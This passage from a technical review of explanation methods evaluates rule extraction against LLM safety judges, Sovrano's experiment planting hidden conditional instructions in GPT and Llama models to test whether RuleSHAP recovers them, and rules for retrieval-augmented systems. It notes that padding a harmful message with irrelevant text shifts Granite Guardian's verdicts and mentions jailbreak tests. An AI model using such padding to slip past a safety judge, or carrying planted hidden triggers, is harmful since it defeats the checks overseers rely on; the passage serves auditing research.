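The highest figures are the least informative because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, and the judges recognise nearly all of them. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports that this version of Granite Guardian flagged 100% of HarmBench and 99% of SimpleSafetyTests, and that Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% and 99%. A rule that labels everything harmful would therefore agree with either judge at least 96% of the time on both datasets. GloVE's 95–98% is no better than this rule would achieve, and neither is GELPE's 99% for Llama Guard.

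GELPE's scores of 22% and 34% for Granite Guardian are stranger. A decision tree fitted to answers that are almost all "harmful" should at least learn to predict "harmful". The low scores may reflect how the researchers set up the baseline, so GloVE's large lead over GELPE on these datasets is weak evidence that GloVE is the better method.

On the OpenAI moderation data, most of which Llama Guard considers harmless, GloVE agreed with Llama Guard less often than a rule that labels every text harmless would. An ablation study tested the method with and without its FactReasoner check. Without the check, the rules agreed with Llama Guard on 73% of texts but had an F1 score of zero, so they never correctly predicted a "harmful" verdict. All their agreement was on texts that Llama Guard called harmless. A rule that labels everything harmless would therefore agree on at least 73% of texts, while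 the full method agreed on 57% in the main test and 56% in the ablation study.

GloVE's best result is for Granite Guardian on the same data, with an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.85. Those scores are possible together only if the judge called between about 48% and 65% of the texts harmful. Always giving the same answer would therefore have matched the judge on at most about 65% of the texts, so in this case the rules did capture something about how the judge tells texts apart.

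#### What the entailment check contributes

Gajcin and colleagues report that removing the check lowered fidelity to Granite Guardian on every dataset except HarmBench, where it rose from 93% to 100%. On SimpleSafetyTests, it fell from 99% to zero. Fidelity to Llama Guard fell from 77% to 32% on SafeRLHF but rose from 57% to 69% on XSTest.

Several of these swings look like a change from one constant answer to the other. The rules without the check disagreed with Granite Guardian on every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests, as they would if they labelled every prompt harmless. On BeaverTails they had an accuracy of 64% and an F1 of 0.78. A rule that labels everything harmful would get the same scores if the judge called 64% of the texts harmful. That F1 is higher than the full method's 0.67, so a constant answer can score well on F1 too. The ablation therefore gives little evidence that the check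 makes the concepts more accurate. The full method's fidelity on the OpenAI data differed by nine points between the main test and the ablation, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

#### When the judge changes and the rules don't

In another experiment, closer to the edits discussed earlier, Gajcin and colleagues altered 100 texts from each of several datasets in ways that shouldn't change the correct label, then measured accuracy against those labels. On the OpenAI data, adding unrelated text before and after each passage lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points and raised the accuracy of GloVE's rules by 4 points.

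The researchers count this as robustness, which would be a virtue if the rules were meant to replace the judge. But the rules failed as a description of the judge, because they missed a large change in its behaviour. The rules and the judge were about equally accurate in the main test. If that was also true of these 100 texts before the edit, they must have disagreed on about a third of them after it. A company using the judge as a filter would want to know that padding a harmful message with irrelevant text can change the verdict, but it would not learn this from the rules.

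#### The user study

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people predict the judge's verdicts. They recruited 18 people from their own organisation, gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's, and showed both groups ten prompts from XSTest. People with GloVE's rules predicted the verdict correctly 60% of the time, and people with GELPE's rules 58%. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, it was about two predictions out of 90.

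Neither figure is much better than a constant guess might achieve. XSTest tests whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones (*OneShield*, 2025), so always guessing "harmless" would match a perfect judge on 56% of the dataset. The study had no group without rules, so it can't show whether either set helped. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but this was one of several ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules. Even someone who followed the rules perfectly would have made many mistakes, because the rules matched the judges on only 60–74% of XSTest.

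### Planting rules in language models

Fidelity is a poor guide to whether a rule is true, partly because nobody knows the judge's real rule. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025, revised 2026), Sovrano planted known rules in five older models (three GPT and two Llama) and tested which methods could find them.

Sovrano converted text into a table that existing methods can handle. Sovrano had each model suggest thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality, then rate every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including how common, technical, controversial, interdisciplinary, positive and negative it is. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, rated child marriage 1 for positivity and 4 for negativity, and Zumba 4 for positivity and 2 for negativity. The model then wrote an explanation of each topic, which Sovrano scored on seven measures. Software calculated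 length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and a language model rated slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification. The 11 properties are the table's input columns, and the seven measures are its output columns.

Sovrano planted the rules with a program that looked up a topic's ratings and added an instruction to the model's prompt whenever they met a condition:

| Type of condition | Condition | Instruction |
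|---|---|---|
| One property | Commonness of 4 or less | Answer in one sentence (for other topics, several paragraphs) |
| Two properties together | Commonness of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more | Write several paragraphs, and if positivity is at least 4, also use a subjective, negative tone |
| Disconnected values | Interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5, added to the two-property conditions | Use convoluted language |

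Under the one-property rule, both GPT and Llama models should give short answers about obscure topics and long ones about familiar topics. "Air Pollution", with a commonness of 5, got a long explanation, while "Age and Gender Parity Measures", with a commonness of 2, got one sentence. Each instruction can affect several measures, so Sovrano counts each pair of a condition and an affected measure as a separate trigger. This gives 14 triggers: 3 for the one-property template, 5 for the two-property template and 6 for the template with disconnected values.

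### How SHAP guides the search for rules

The main baseline is RuleFit, a 2008 method that fits many small decision trees to the table and treats every path through a tree as a candidate rule, such as "commonness is 2 or less and positivity is 3 or more". It then predicts the output for each topic as a weighted sum of the rules that apply. To keep the list short, it uses LASSO, which penalises non-zero weights so that most rules end up with a weight of zero.

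RuleSHAP adds SHAP scores at two points. It first calculates how much each property contributes to the output across all topics and converts these contributions into shares that add up to 1. When it grows the trees, it picks properties at random, favouring those with larger shares. This makes the properties in the planted rule more likely to appear together in a candidate rule.

The shares also change the penalty. RuleSHAP chooses the weights *w* that minimise

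½‖*v* − *Xw*‖² + α Σ*ⱼ* |*wⱼ*| / (*ρⱼ* + ε)

Here *v* holds the output scores, and *X* records which rules apply to which topics, so the first term is the prediction error. In the second term, α sets the strength of the penalty, *ρⱼ* is the average share of the properties in rule *j*, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose commonness has a share of 0.4, positivity 0.3 and controversy 0.02. A rule about commonness and positivity has an average share of 0.35, so its penalty is multiplied by about 3. A rule about controversy alone has its penalty multiplied by about 50, so it remains only if it greatly improves the predictions.

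RuleSHAP ranks the surviving rules by the size of their weights. RuleFit's ranking also depends on how many cases a rule covers, so rules that apply to very few or very many cases rank lower. Sovrano dropped the coverage factor because a planted rule may affect only a few topics.

### Which planted rules the methods recovered

To count as recovered, a planted rule must match an extracted rule exactly, with the same output, the same properties and equivalent thresholds. The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a planted rule a score of 1 if the first match is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. With a cutoff of 1, only the top rule counts, so the measure is just the share of triggers for which the top rule is correct. RuleFit scored 0.314 and RuleSHAP 0.571. With 14 triggers in each of five models, these scores mean 22 and 40 successes out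 of 70:

| Type of condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 6 of 15 (40%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Two properties together | 8 of 25 (32%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Disconnected values | 8 of 30 (27%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All | 22 of 70 (31%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |

A single decision tree recovered none of the triggers. Most of RuleSHAP's advantage comes from using SHAP to grow the trees. Without that step, RuleSHAP recovered 13 triggers, and without the adjusted penalty it recovered 33. Results varied between models, from 5 of 14 triggers in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 of 14 in GPT-4o.

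RuleSHAP's gain over RuleFit is largest where properties act together, which is also where GloVE's format fails. Most of the gain, 13 of the 18 extra triggers recovered, comes from the language model's ratings. RuleSHAP recovered 18 of 40 triggers on those ratings and RuleFit 5. On the four measures that come from software, RuleSHAP recovered 22 of 30 and RuleFit 17. Sovrano treats the ratings as secondary evidence because a language model may rate text in a biased way.

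The figures for disconnected values probably overstate how well RuleSHAP handles such conditions. The third template includes the conditions of the second, so some of its triggers don't involve disconnected values. For GPT-4o under this template, the top rule for length was that uncommon, positive topics get longer explanations, which is the two-property rule again. The condition on interdisciplinarity is harder to recover because a path through a tree can describe only an unbroken range for each property. One rule can cover a score of 3, or everything from 1 to 5, but not 1, 3 and 5 without 2 and 4. Sovrano still counts the trigger for reading difficulty in GPT-4o as exactly recovered, so a rule that covered only part of the condition presumably counted as a match.

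An investigator who doesn't know the real rule would also face a long list, since RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. The top rule was wrong 43% of the time in these tests, and the list doesn't show when it is wrong.

### Similar topics instead of edits

SHAP normally changes some features of an input and runs the model again. To measure how much Zumba's positivity rating contributes to the model's explanation of it, an investigator would need a topic with a lower positivity rating but the same ratings for commonness, complexity and other features. Editing the prompt "Explain Zumba" can't produce such a topic, so RuleSHAP finds the topic in its collection whose ratings are closest to the combination it needs and uses the explanation the model has already written for that topic.

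This saves many queries, and because every input is a real topic, the model never receives a strange one. But the substitute also differs from the original in ways that the 11 ratings don't record, and any of those differences could have changed the output. The same problem arises with the existing photographs that Filandrianos and colleagues compared.

The closest topic also may not be very close to the combination it stands in for, because eleven properties with five levels each allow about 49 million combinations, and no model had more than 10,544 topics. Sovrano doesn't claim a limit on the resulting error, but did find that when several topics were equally close, choosing a different one changed the sentiment and subjectivity scores by less than 0.05 on average. That supports the way RuleSHAP breaks ties, but it doesn't measure how far the chosen topics are from the combinations.

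The planted rules hardly test this weakness. The program that switched the instructions on used only the 11 ratings, and RuleSHAP worked from the same ratings. Other differences between topics could add noise but could not be the planted cause. The program also calculated the ratings once and reused them, so variation between ratings could not obscure the rule. When Sovrano reworded the rating prompt for 80 topics, the ratings from different versions had an average correlation of only 0.70. A model's natural tendency may not follow any of the 11 properties exactly, or may depend on a property nobody rated.

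Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on models without planted rules. One of the rules it found for GPT-4o was that the model explains common topics in easier language. This pattern might come from the model or from the topics themselves. Whoever writes it, an explanation of "Pathological Mechanisms in Neurovascular Coupling" needs more long technical words than an explanation of "Charity Shop Purchases".

For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect had the same direction for 97% of the topics that Sovrano held back, so the patterns are stable, but patterns that came from the topics' vocabulary would be just as stable. In a further test, one rule picked out 173 topics on which the model tended to write subjectively, and an instruction to write objectively lowered the average subjectivity of its explanations of those topics from 0.53 to 0.15. The rule can therefore select explanations worth correcting, but the test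 doesn't show that the properties in the rule made them subjective, because the same instruction would probably work on other topics too.

### Agreeing with a model and finding its rule

Sovrano also used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure whether the top rule applies to the same topics as the planted one, even if its wording differs. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It would have been a good choice for GloVE, because it gives no credit for a constant answer. The two methods were almost equal by this measure, with a median of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, although RuleSHAP found the exact planted rule nearly twice as often.

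A rule can include an irrelevant condition because properties tend to occur together. Two of RuleSHAP's rules for the length of GPT-4o's explanations were "uncommon and positive", which Sovrano had planted, and "uncommon, positive and interdisciplinary", which adds a condition unrelated to length. If most uncommon, positive topics in the collection are also interdisciplinary, the two rules apply to nearly the same topics, and more data of the same kind won't clearly separate them. Either rule can predict the length of explanations of similar topics, but only the planted rule is reliable for unusual topics or after someone changes the prompt.

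The easiest way to decide between them is to find uncommon, positive topics that are not interdisciplinary and check how long their explanations are. Editing the input gives better evidence where it is possible, as with the question about fish. Sovrano recommends something similar, describing the extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" that still need targeted counterfactual tests.

Another option is to look inside the model. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) argue that existing methods usually produce rules with no connection to the model's internal workings. Their method, MechaRule, switches off small groups of neurons and checks whether this disrupts the behaviour that a rule describes. In tests on arithmetic and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards),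 it found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the computation needed to test every neuron. It worked better when the starting rule was close to the model's real behaviour. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside investigators rarely have.

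## Can a rule be required to hold without exception?

Most merged rules usually hold but have exceptions. Even an anchor may fail for 5% of the inputs it covers. Exceptions matter most when someone gives the rule to the person it affects. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her credit history is under ten years. If her neighbour has a shorter history and got the loan, she has good reason to distrust the explanation. Some researchers therefore look for rules with no exceptions. Each of their methods fixes a set of cases and guarantees the rule only within that set, so the guarantee means little to anyone who doesn't know what the set contains.

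### Rules about sets of documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt to help answer a question. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, look for documents that always lead to a certain kind of answer. They remove some of the documents, ask the same question again and check whether the answer meets a condition, such as "recommends an ineffective treatment". A program can check some conditions by matching text, and a second language model can judge the rest. Removing a whole document usually leaves a natural prompt, which deleting a word from a sentence often doesn't.

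Let *s* be the set of retrieved documents, *c* the rest of the prompt and *M* the model, and let *O* be 1 if an answer meets the condition and 0 otherwise. A set of documents *r* gives a valid rule if

*O*(*M*(*t*, *c*)) = 1 for every *t* with *r* ⊆ *t* ⊆ *s*

The answer must meet the condition for every subset of the retrieved documents that contains all of *r*. If the system retrieved *n* documents and the rule names *k* of them, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such subsets.

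In the researchers' example, someone asks for an effective treatment for fatigue from Long COVID. The system retrieves three documents, and the chatbot keeps recommending calcium supplements. Suppose document 2 is the cause. The search starts with all three documents and works down to smaller sets:

| Documents in the prompt | Recommended treatment | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Ineffective | Asks, and finds a rule |
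| 1, 2 | Ineffective | Asks, and finds a rule |
| 1, 3 | Effective | Asks, and finds a failure |
| 2, 3 | Ineffective | Asks, and finds a rule |
| 1 | Effective | Skips |
| 2 | Ineffective | Asks, and finds a rule |
| 3 | Effective | Skips |
| None | Effective | Skips |

The failure of {1, 3} rules out every smaller set inside it. A rule for document 1 would have to hold for every subset that contains document 1, and {1, 3} is one of them. The search therefore doesn't query the chatbot with document 1 alone, because the answer would make no difference. The same goes for document 3 and for the empty set. The idea comes from the search for frequent itemsets, which skips any set that contains an infrequent one.

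The search needs five calls to the model instead of eight and finds four rules. The rule for document 2 covers the other three, so it is the only one worth reporting. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interactive tool based on this search, calls such a rule minimal because no smaller set of documents would give a valid rule. Requiring minimality keeps irrelevant documents out of the rule. If the chatbot recommended calcium whatever it read, every set would give a valid rule, and the minimal one would be the empty set, so the recommendation would not be attributed to any document.

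Rorseth and colleagues also define omission rules, which hold for every subset that leaves out certain documents. In the example, leaving out document 2 always leads to an effective treatment. Together, the two rules show that document 2 alone determines the outcome. Finding the omission rule separately would take five more calls, but two would repeat earlier ones, so a search that stores its answers can find both rules in eight calls.

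#### Savings in model calls

The researchers tested the search on GPT-5 Mini with 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each question should require facts from two documents. They added irrelevant documents until there were ten, which gives 1,024 subsets. Retention rules, the kind defined first, named documents that always led to a correct answer, and omission rules named documents whose absence always led to a wrong one. The search skipped up to 50% of the subsets for retention rules and up to 70% for omission rules. The table shows the approximate number of calls with ten documents, next to the number that a perfectly obedient model would need if it answered correctly only when it had both necessary documents:

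| Search | Calls with GPT-5 Mini | Calls with an obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Retention rules | About 500 | 258 |
| Omission rules | About 250 | 769 |
| Both | About 750 | 1,024 |

The figures for the obedient model come from counting. Of the 1,024 subsets, 256 contain both necessary documents, and each of these gives a retention rule. Two failures, one for each necessary document left out, rule out the other 768.

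GPT-5 Mini reversed the pattern because it often answered correctly without both documents. It sometimes guessed, perhaps from its training data, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Supposedly irrelevant documents also sometimes helped. For example, documents about Beastie Boys songs released before The Shins formed in 1996 were enough to show which band formed first. More sets of documents than expected therefore guaranteed a correct answer, and fewer of the possible omissions guaranteed a wrong one.

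The search can skip only the sets below one that fails, so it needs the most calls when many rules hold. With ten documents, it may stop after one call or need all 1,024, and each extra document doubles the maximum. Rorseth and colleagues treat ten documents as the practical limit and expect a search of that size to take a few minutes.

#### One question at a time

A rule about one of ten documents summarises 512 versions of the prompt, but it is still a local rule because every version asks the same question. The rule about document 2 is guaranteed to hold only for the question about Long COVID fatigue and those three documents. It may fail if the question is about headaches, if the same question is reworded, if the documents are reordered, or if the system retrieves a fourth document that corrects the second. To show that document 2 generally leads to bad advice, someone would have to repeat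 the search for many questions for which the system retrieves it.

### Rules that no past case contradicts

In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) also explain one case at a time, but they check each rule against a whole dataset. They call a rule globally consistent if the model gives the same prediction for every case in the dataset that meets the rule's conditions. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) give an example of such a rule for a borrower whom a model rated high risk. All 700 people in the data with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73 got the same rating.

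For a case *e*, the method chooses the rule that maximises

*a* × (number of cases covered) − *b* × (number of conditions)

subject to three constraints:

- The rule covers *e*.
- Every case with the opposite prediction fails at least one condition.
- The number of conditions stays within a fixed limit.

The user sets the weights. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, an extra condition is worth adding only if it lets the rule cover more than ten additional cases.

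The second constraint makes the problem hard. Take an invented applicant with a credit score of 60 who uses 80% of her credit limit and has had credit for 3 years. The model rates her a high risk, and three people in the data a low risk:

| Rated low risk | Score | Credit used | Years of credit | Conditions that exclude this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 72 | 85% | 2 | Score of 60 or less |
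| Person B | 58 | 40% | 3 | At least 80% used |
| Person C | 70 | 30% | 9 | Either of these, or 3 years or less |

The shortest rule that excludes all three people needs the conditions on credit used and score. Finding the fewest conditions that together exclude everyone is a version of the minimum set cover problem. This problem has no known fast solution for large cases, but standard software can often solve it in practice.

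The method then widens the ranges to cover more people. In this example, it could widen the rule to "score below 72 and more than 40% used" before reaching person A or B. The widened rule has no exceptions in the data, but it also covers a new applicant with a score of 71 who uses 41% of her limit, and the data may contain nobody like her. Maximising coverage extends a rule up to the nearest known exception, so new exceptions are most likely near its edges.

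In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) tested the method on 9,871 applications for credit secured on a home, using eight types of model. When they kept the numerical features as they were, the average rule had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people, and each rule took less than 30 seconds to find. But one rule in twenty covered 13 people or fewer, and a rule with no exceptions among 13 people is much weaker evidence than one with none among 1,020.

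The researchers call their rules "summary-explanations" because a rule can be true of all the model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. If everyone with a short credit history gets a high-risk rating, the rule linking the two holds even if the model never uses credit history. An investigator would still have to edit the credit history to find out whether it affects the rating.

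### From past cases to all possible cases

A dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of feature values. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, therefore require a rule to hold for every combination that meets its conditions. Suppose a bank's data include a few customers with ten open accounts, and the model denied them all. The rule "if a customer has ten open accounts, the model denies them" passes Rudin and Shaposhnik's test. It fails the stricter test if the model would approve a customer with ten accounts under any combination of age, income and other features.

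On census data about income, 97.4% of the rules from the set-cover method and about 87% of anchors failed the stricter test. Some of the combinations of feature values on which they failed may describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Such failures matter little to a bank that wants to give its customers reliable explanations, but more to someone who wants to know what the model would do with unfamiliar inputs.

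Trying every combination would take far too long, so Geng and colleagues build rules out of counterfactuals. In their example, the model denies a loan to a 50-year-old with 4 open accounts, an income of 500 and debts of 10,000:

1. Propose a rule, such as "50 or under with at least 4 accounts, denied".
2. Keep those conditions true and search for changes to the applicant that would get her approved. The search finds two approved versions, one with 5 accounts and an income of 900, the other with an income of 600 and debts of 2,000.
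3. Add conditions that exclude these versions. "Income of 500 or less" excludes both.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more counterfactuals.

This works because a rule without exceptions must exclude every counterfactual, so each counterfactual must break at least one of its conditions. Counterfactuals and exceptionless rules therefore describe the same boundary. But the program that searches for counterfactuals tries only a sample of values, so it can disprove a rule by finding an exception but can also miss exceptions that exist. This makes the 97.4% better supported than the claim that the new rules have no exceptions.

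The four guarantees therefore apply to very different sets:

| Method | Where the rule must hold |
|---|---|
| Anchors | Nearly all edited copies of one input that keep the anchor |
| Rorseth and colleagues | Every subset of one question's documents that contains the named ones |
| Rudin and Shaposhnik | Every case in the dataset that meets the conditions |
| Geng and colleagues | Every possible combination of values that meets the conditions, as far as the search can tell |

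### Consistency and sufficiency

When rules do have exceptions, it helps to measure how common they are across all of a method's explanations. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photographs *with the same explanation* that get the same label. Sufficiency is the share of *all photographs containing a zebra* that get the same label, including those that the method explained by pointing to a baobab tree. For a model *f* and an explanation method *e*:

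consistency(*x*) = *P*(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*))

sufficiency(*x*) = *P*(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′)

Averaging over cases gives a score for the whole method. For an if-then rule, sufficiency equals precision on real cases, and a globally consistent rule has a sufficiency of 1 on its dataset.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ, as they did for one man in the census data. The model predicted that he earned $50,000 or less. An anchor found with a low precision threshold was the explanation for 2,364 people, and the model made that prediction for all of them, so the anchor's consistency was 1. But 7,438 people met its conditions, and the model made the same prediction for only 7,049 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95. With a stricter threshold, the anchor covered 1,690 people and its sufficiency rose to 0.98.

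High consistency alone proves little. SHAP scores always have perfect consistency because they add up to the model's output, so identical scores imply identical answers. Sufficiency is more demanding, but it requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to another case. A list of scores doesn't provide one, so *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of how well treatments work, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

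To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take each case in a sample, find the other cases that share or meet its explanation, and count how many got the same answer. A case with no matches scores zero. They tried this on film reviews with a method that highlights every word. Its true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, since two reviews with the same words get the same rating, but no two reviews were identical, so both estimates were zero. A low estimate can therefore mean that an explanation is wrong or that the sample had no matching cases to test it. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, and so 2,048 possible explanations, the true value was again 1, but the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

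Both measures also depend on the population. When the researchers divided the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP had the highest in the other. A rule with no exceptions among a bank's current customers may have exceptions once the bank starts lending in another country.

### Why very local explanations are hard to audit

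The problem of explanations without companions is worse for outsiders. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a regulator or a group of rejected job applicants who don't trust the company. They can pool the decisions and explanations the company gave *n* people, but they can't query the model. Each explanation consists of a region around one person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. They want to estimate how many of the explanations have a rule that disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the people in its region.

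To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people it covers. If it covers one person in a million, a sample of 10,000 people would contain another such person only about 1% of the time, so the company could have invented the explanation without anyone noticing.

Let *λ* be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor needs roughly 1/*λ* cases. With fewer, the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe a method that needs only a number of cases proportional to 1/*λ* for a fixed accuracy. In the worst case, then, the size of the smallest region largely determines how much data an audit needs, though some models may be easier to audit.

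Regions can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. The researchers construct a simple example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle one a different answer. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere has a ball around that point as its region, it must either be wrong for at least a sixth of that region or cover at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

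Rules about tables of data are much easier to check. An average rule in Rudin and Shaposhnik's test covered about a tenth of the applicants, so a few hundred new applicants would include dozens to test it on. Each rule that covered 13 people would probably apply to one of those new applicants or none. Anchors for tables also aim for large coverage, but anchors for images cover mostly composite pictures that never occur naturally, so the auditor would have nothing to compare.

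An investigator who can query the model can check a rule more thoroughly, because they can edit inputs to create cases inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need access to more than decisions and explanations. An explanation that matches the model throughout its region could still mislead people in other ways.

### When the model's answers vary

All these guarantees assume that the same input always gets the same answer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a rule can fail on a subset that it passed earlier. *RUBEN* acknowledges that randomness in the model, or in a second model that judges the answers, may change which rules the search finds.

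The more cases a rule covers, the more chances it has to fail. Suppose a document leads to an ineffective recommendation 99% of the time, independently for each prompt. If the system retrieved three documents, a rule naming only that document covers four subsets and has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of holding throughout one run of the search. If the system retrieved ten, the rule covers 512 subsets and the chance falls to about 0.6%. A rule that names eight of the ten documents covers only four subsets, so its chance is again 96%. Randomness makes the search miss short, general rules and report long, narrow ones, which could lead someone to blame a complicated combination of documents for what one of them did. One exception at the start, with all ten documents present, would end the search with no rules.

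Rorseth and colleagues tested the effect of randomness with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model 50 questions, each with two necessary documents and three irrelevant ones, and collected up to ten answers for every subset of the documents. They counted a subset as correct if at least half of its answers were correct. They then compared the rules they found with the rules that should hold if both necessary documents were required. Nearly all the omission rules they found were expected, but they missed many other expected ones. They found nearly all the expected retention rules, along with many unexpected ones. These results barely changed between using one answer per subset and using ten, and the researchers conclude that answers to such questions are steady enough for exact rules.

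That is encouraging for short factual questions with five documents, where an expected retention rule covers at most eight subsets. But the comparison measured overall agreement with a list of expected rules, so individual rules could have varied between runs without changing the overall figures.

Voting also changes what the rule means. Suppose that a pair of documents, out of ten, produces a certain kind of answer 90% of the time. The rule covers the 256 subsets that contain both documents. With ten answers per subset and the same voting method, the rule would have about a 96% chance of passing on all 256 and counting as having no exceptions. But someone who asks the chatbot once would have a 10% chance of seeing an exception.

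Errors by the judging model cause a similar problem. An expert checked 100 of its judgments, each on ten answers to the same prompt. The judge had accepted every correct answer, but also 0.90% of the wrong ones. An omission rule requires a wrong answer every time, so accepting even one wrong answer as correct would make the search reject a true rule. If each subset gets one answer and mistakes are independent, the search would reject a true omission rule covering 16 subsets about 13% of the time.

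Rorseth and colleagues suggest that later work could accept rules that reach a minimum precision instead of requiring certainty. For a model whose answers vary, this would more accurately describe what the search can establish, but it would require estimating each rule's precision from repeated answers.

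## How much evidence does a general rule need?

A rule with exceptions is a claim about a rate, and an investigator has to estimate that rate from a limited number of edits. Take an invented study of a visual question-answering model. It uses 400 questions that each mention one colour, and 50 different colours appear among them. Replacing the colour flips 140 answers (35%). Harmlessly rewording the same questions flips 48 (12%). The investigator wants to know which colours matter most:

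| Colour replaced | Edits | Flips | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 120 | 30 | 25% | 18–33% |
| Green | 20 | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
| Mauve | 1 | 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| 47 others | 259 | 96 | 37% | 31–43% |
| All | 400 | 140 | 35% | 30–40% |

The last column is the Wilson interval, a range of true flip rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a flip rate *p* among *n* edits, its ends are

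(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Twenty edits leave the rate for green very uncertain. It could be a little above the average for all colours or more than twice as high.

### The edits that changed nothing

Blue edits are common, but their flip rate is below average, with 30 flips and 90 edits that changed nothing. An investigator who saves only the flips has 30 for blue, 13 for green and 1 for mauve, and might conclude that blue matters most. An investigator who discards the edits that changed nothing, or reports no counts at all, as in the ViLT study, can't calculate the flip rate.

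Ranking by flip rate has the opposite fault, because it puts mauve first based on one question. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) gives a similar example from an imaginary database of 1,000 patients. The rule "if someone takes pine bark extract, they don't have heart disease" has a precision of 100%, but only one patient takes the extract.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, ran into both faults when they merged single-word anchors from thousands of short texts that a classifier had labelled. Ranking words by how many times they were anchors favoured common words, which are anchors by chance many times. When they instead ranked words by the share of their appearances in which they were anchors, the ranking favoured words that had appeared only once.

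Their solution uses the non-anchors too. Let *A*⁺ be the number of times a word is an anchor and *A*⁻ the number of times it isn't. The score is

(1/α) · *A*⁺/Σ*A*⁺ − (1/α − 1) · *A*⁻/Σ*A*⁻

where the sums run over all words and α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. With flips in place of anchors, green scores 2 × 13/140 − 7/260, or 0.16. Blue scores 0.08 and mauve 0.01, so green comes first and a single lucky flip no longer wins.

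For genuine toy reviews, as opposed to spam, ranking words by count put "the", "to", "this" and "was" in the top ten. Ranking by share gave words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The new score's top ten had the same words as the ranking by count, except that "would", "waste", "only" and "price" replaced those four. The researchers then deleted each list's words from the texts and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The ranking by share did worst, but the ranking by count did about as well as the new score, so the evidence for preferring the new score to plain counting comes mostly from reading the lists.

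They also found that accepting anchors on weaker evidence made the method faster and usually improved the final list, presumably because random errors in single texts average out over thousands of texts. An investigator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from one edit to each of many questions than from many edits to a few.

### Flips that any edit would cause

Changing the colour flips 35% of the answers, but rewording alone flips 12%, so colour can't account for the full 35%. The difference is 23 percentage points, or 92 answers. Both edits were made to the same questions, so the investigator can compare their effects question by question. Suppose 30 answers flip under both edits. Then 110 flip only when the colour changes and 18 only when the question is reworded. If the two edits were equally disruptive, these 128 answers would split roughly in half. McNemar's test gives the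 probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual one in that case, and for 110 to 18 that probability is extremely small.

Each colour needs its own baseline too. If harmless rewording flips 8 of the 20 questions about green (40%), the excess for green is 25 points, almost the same as for colours in general. Green's high flip rate would then mostly reflect unstable questions.

Mor and colleagues ran a check of this kind on individual words. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ranked word, added each sentence to every text of the opposite class, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. Then they repeated this with a similar word in its place:

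| Added sentence | Top-ranked word | Fall in accuracy | Control word | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
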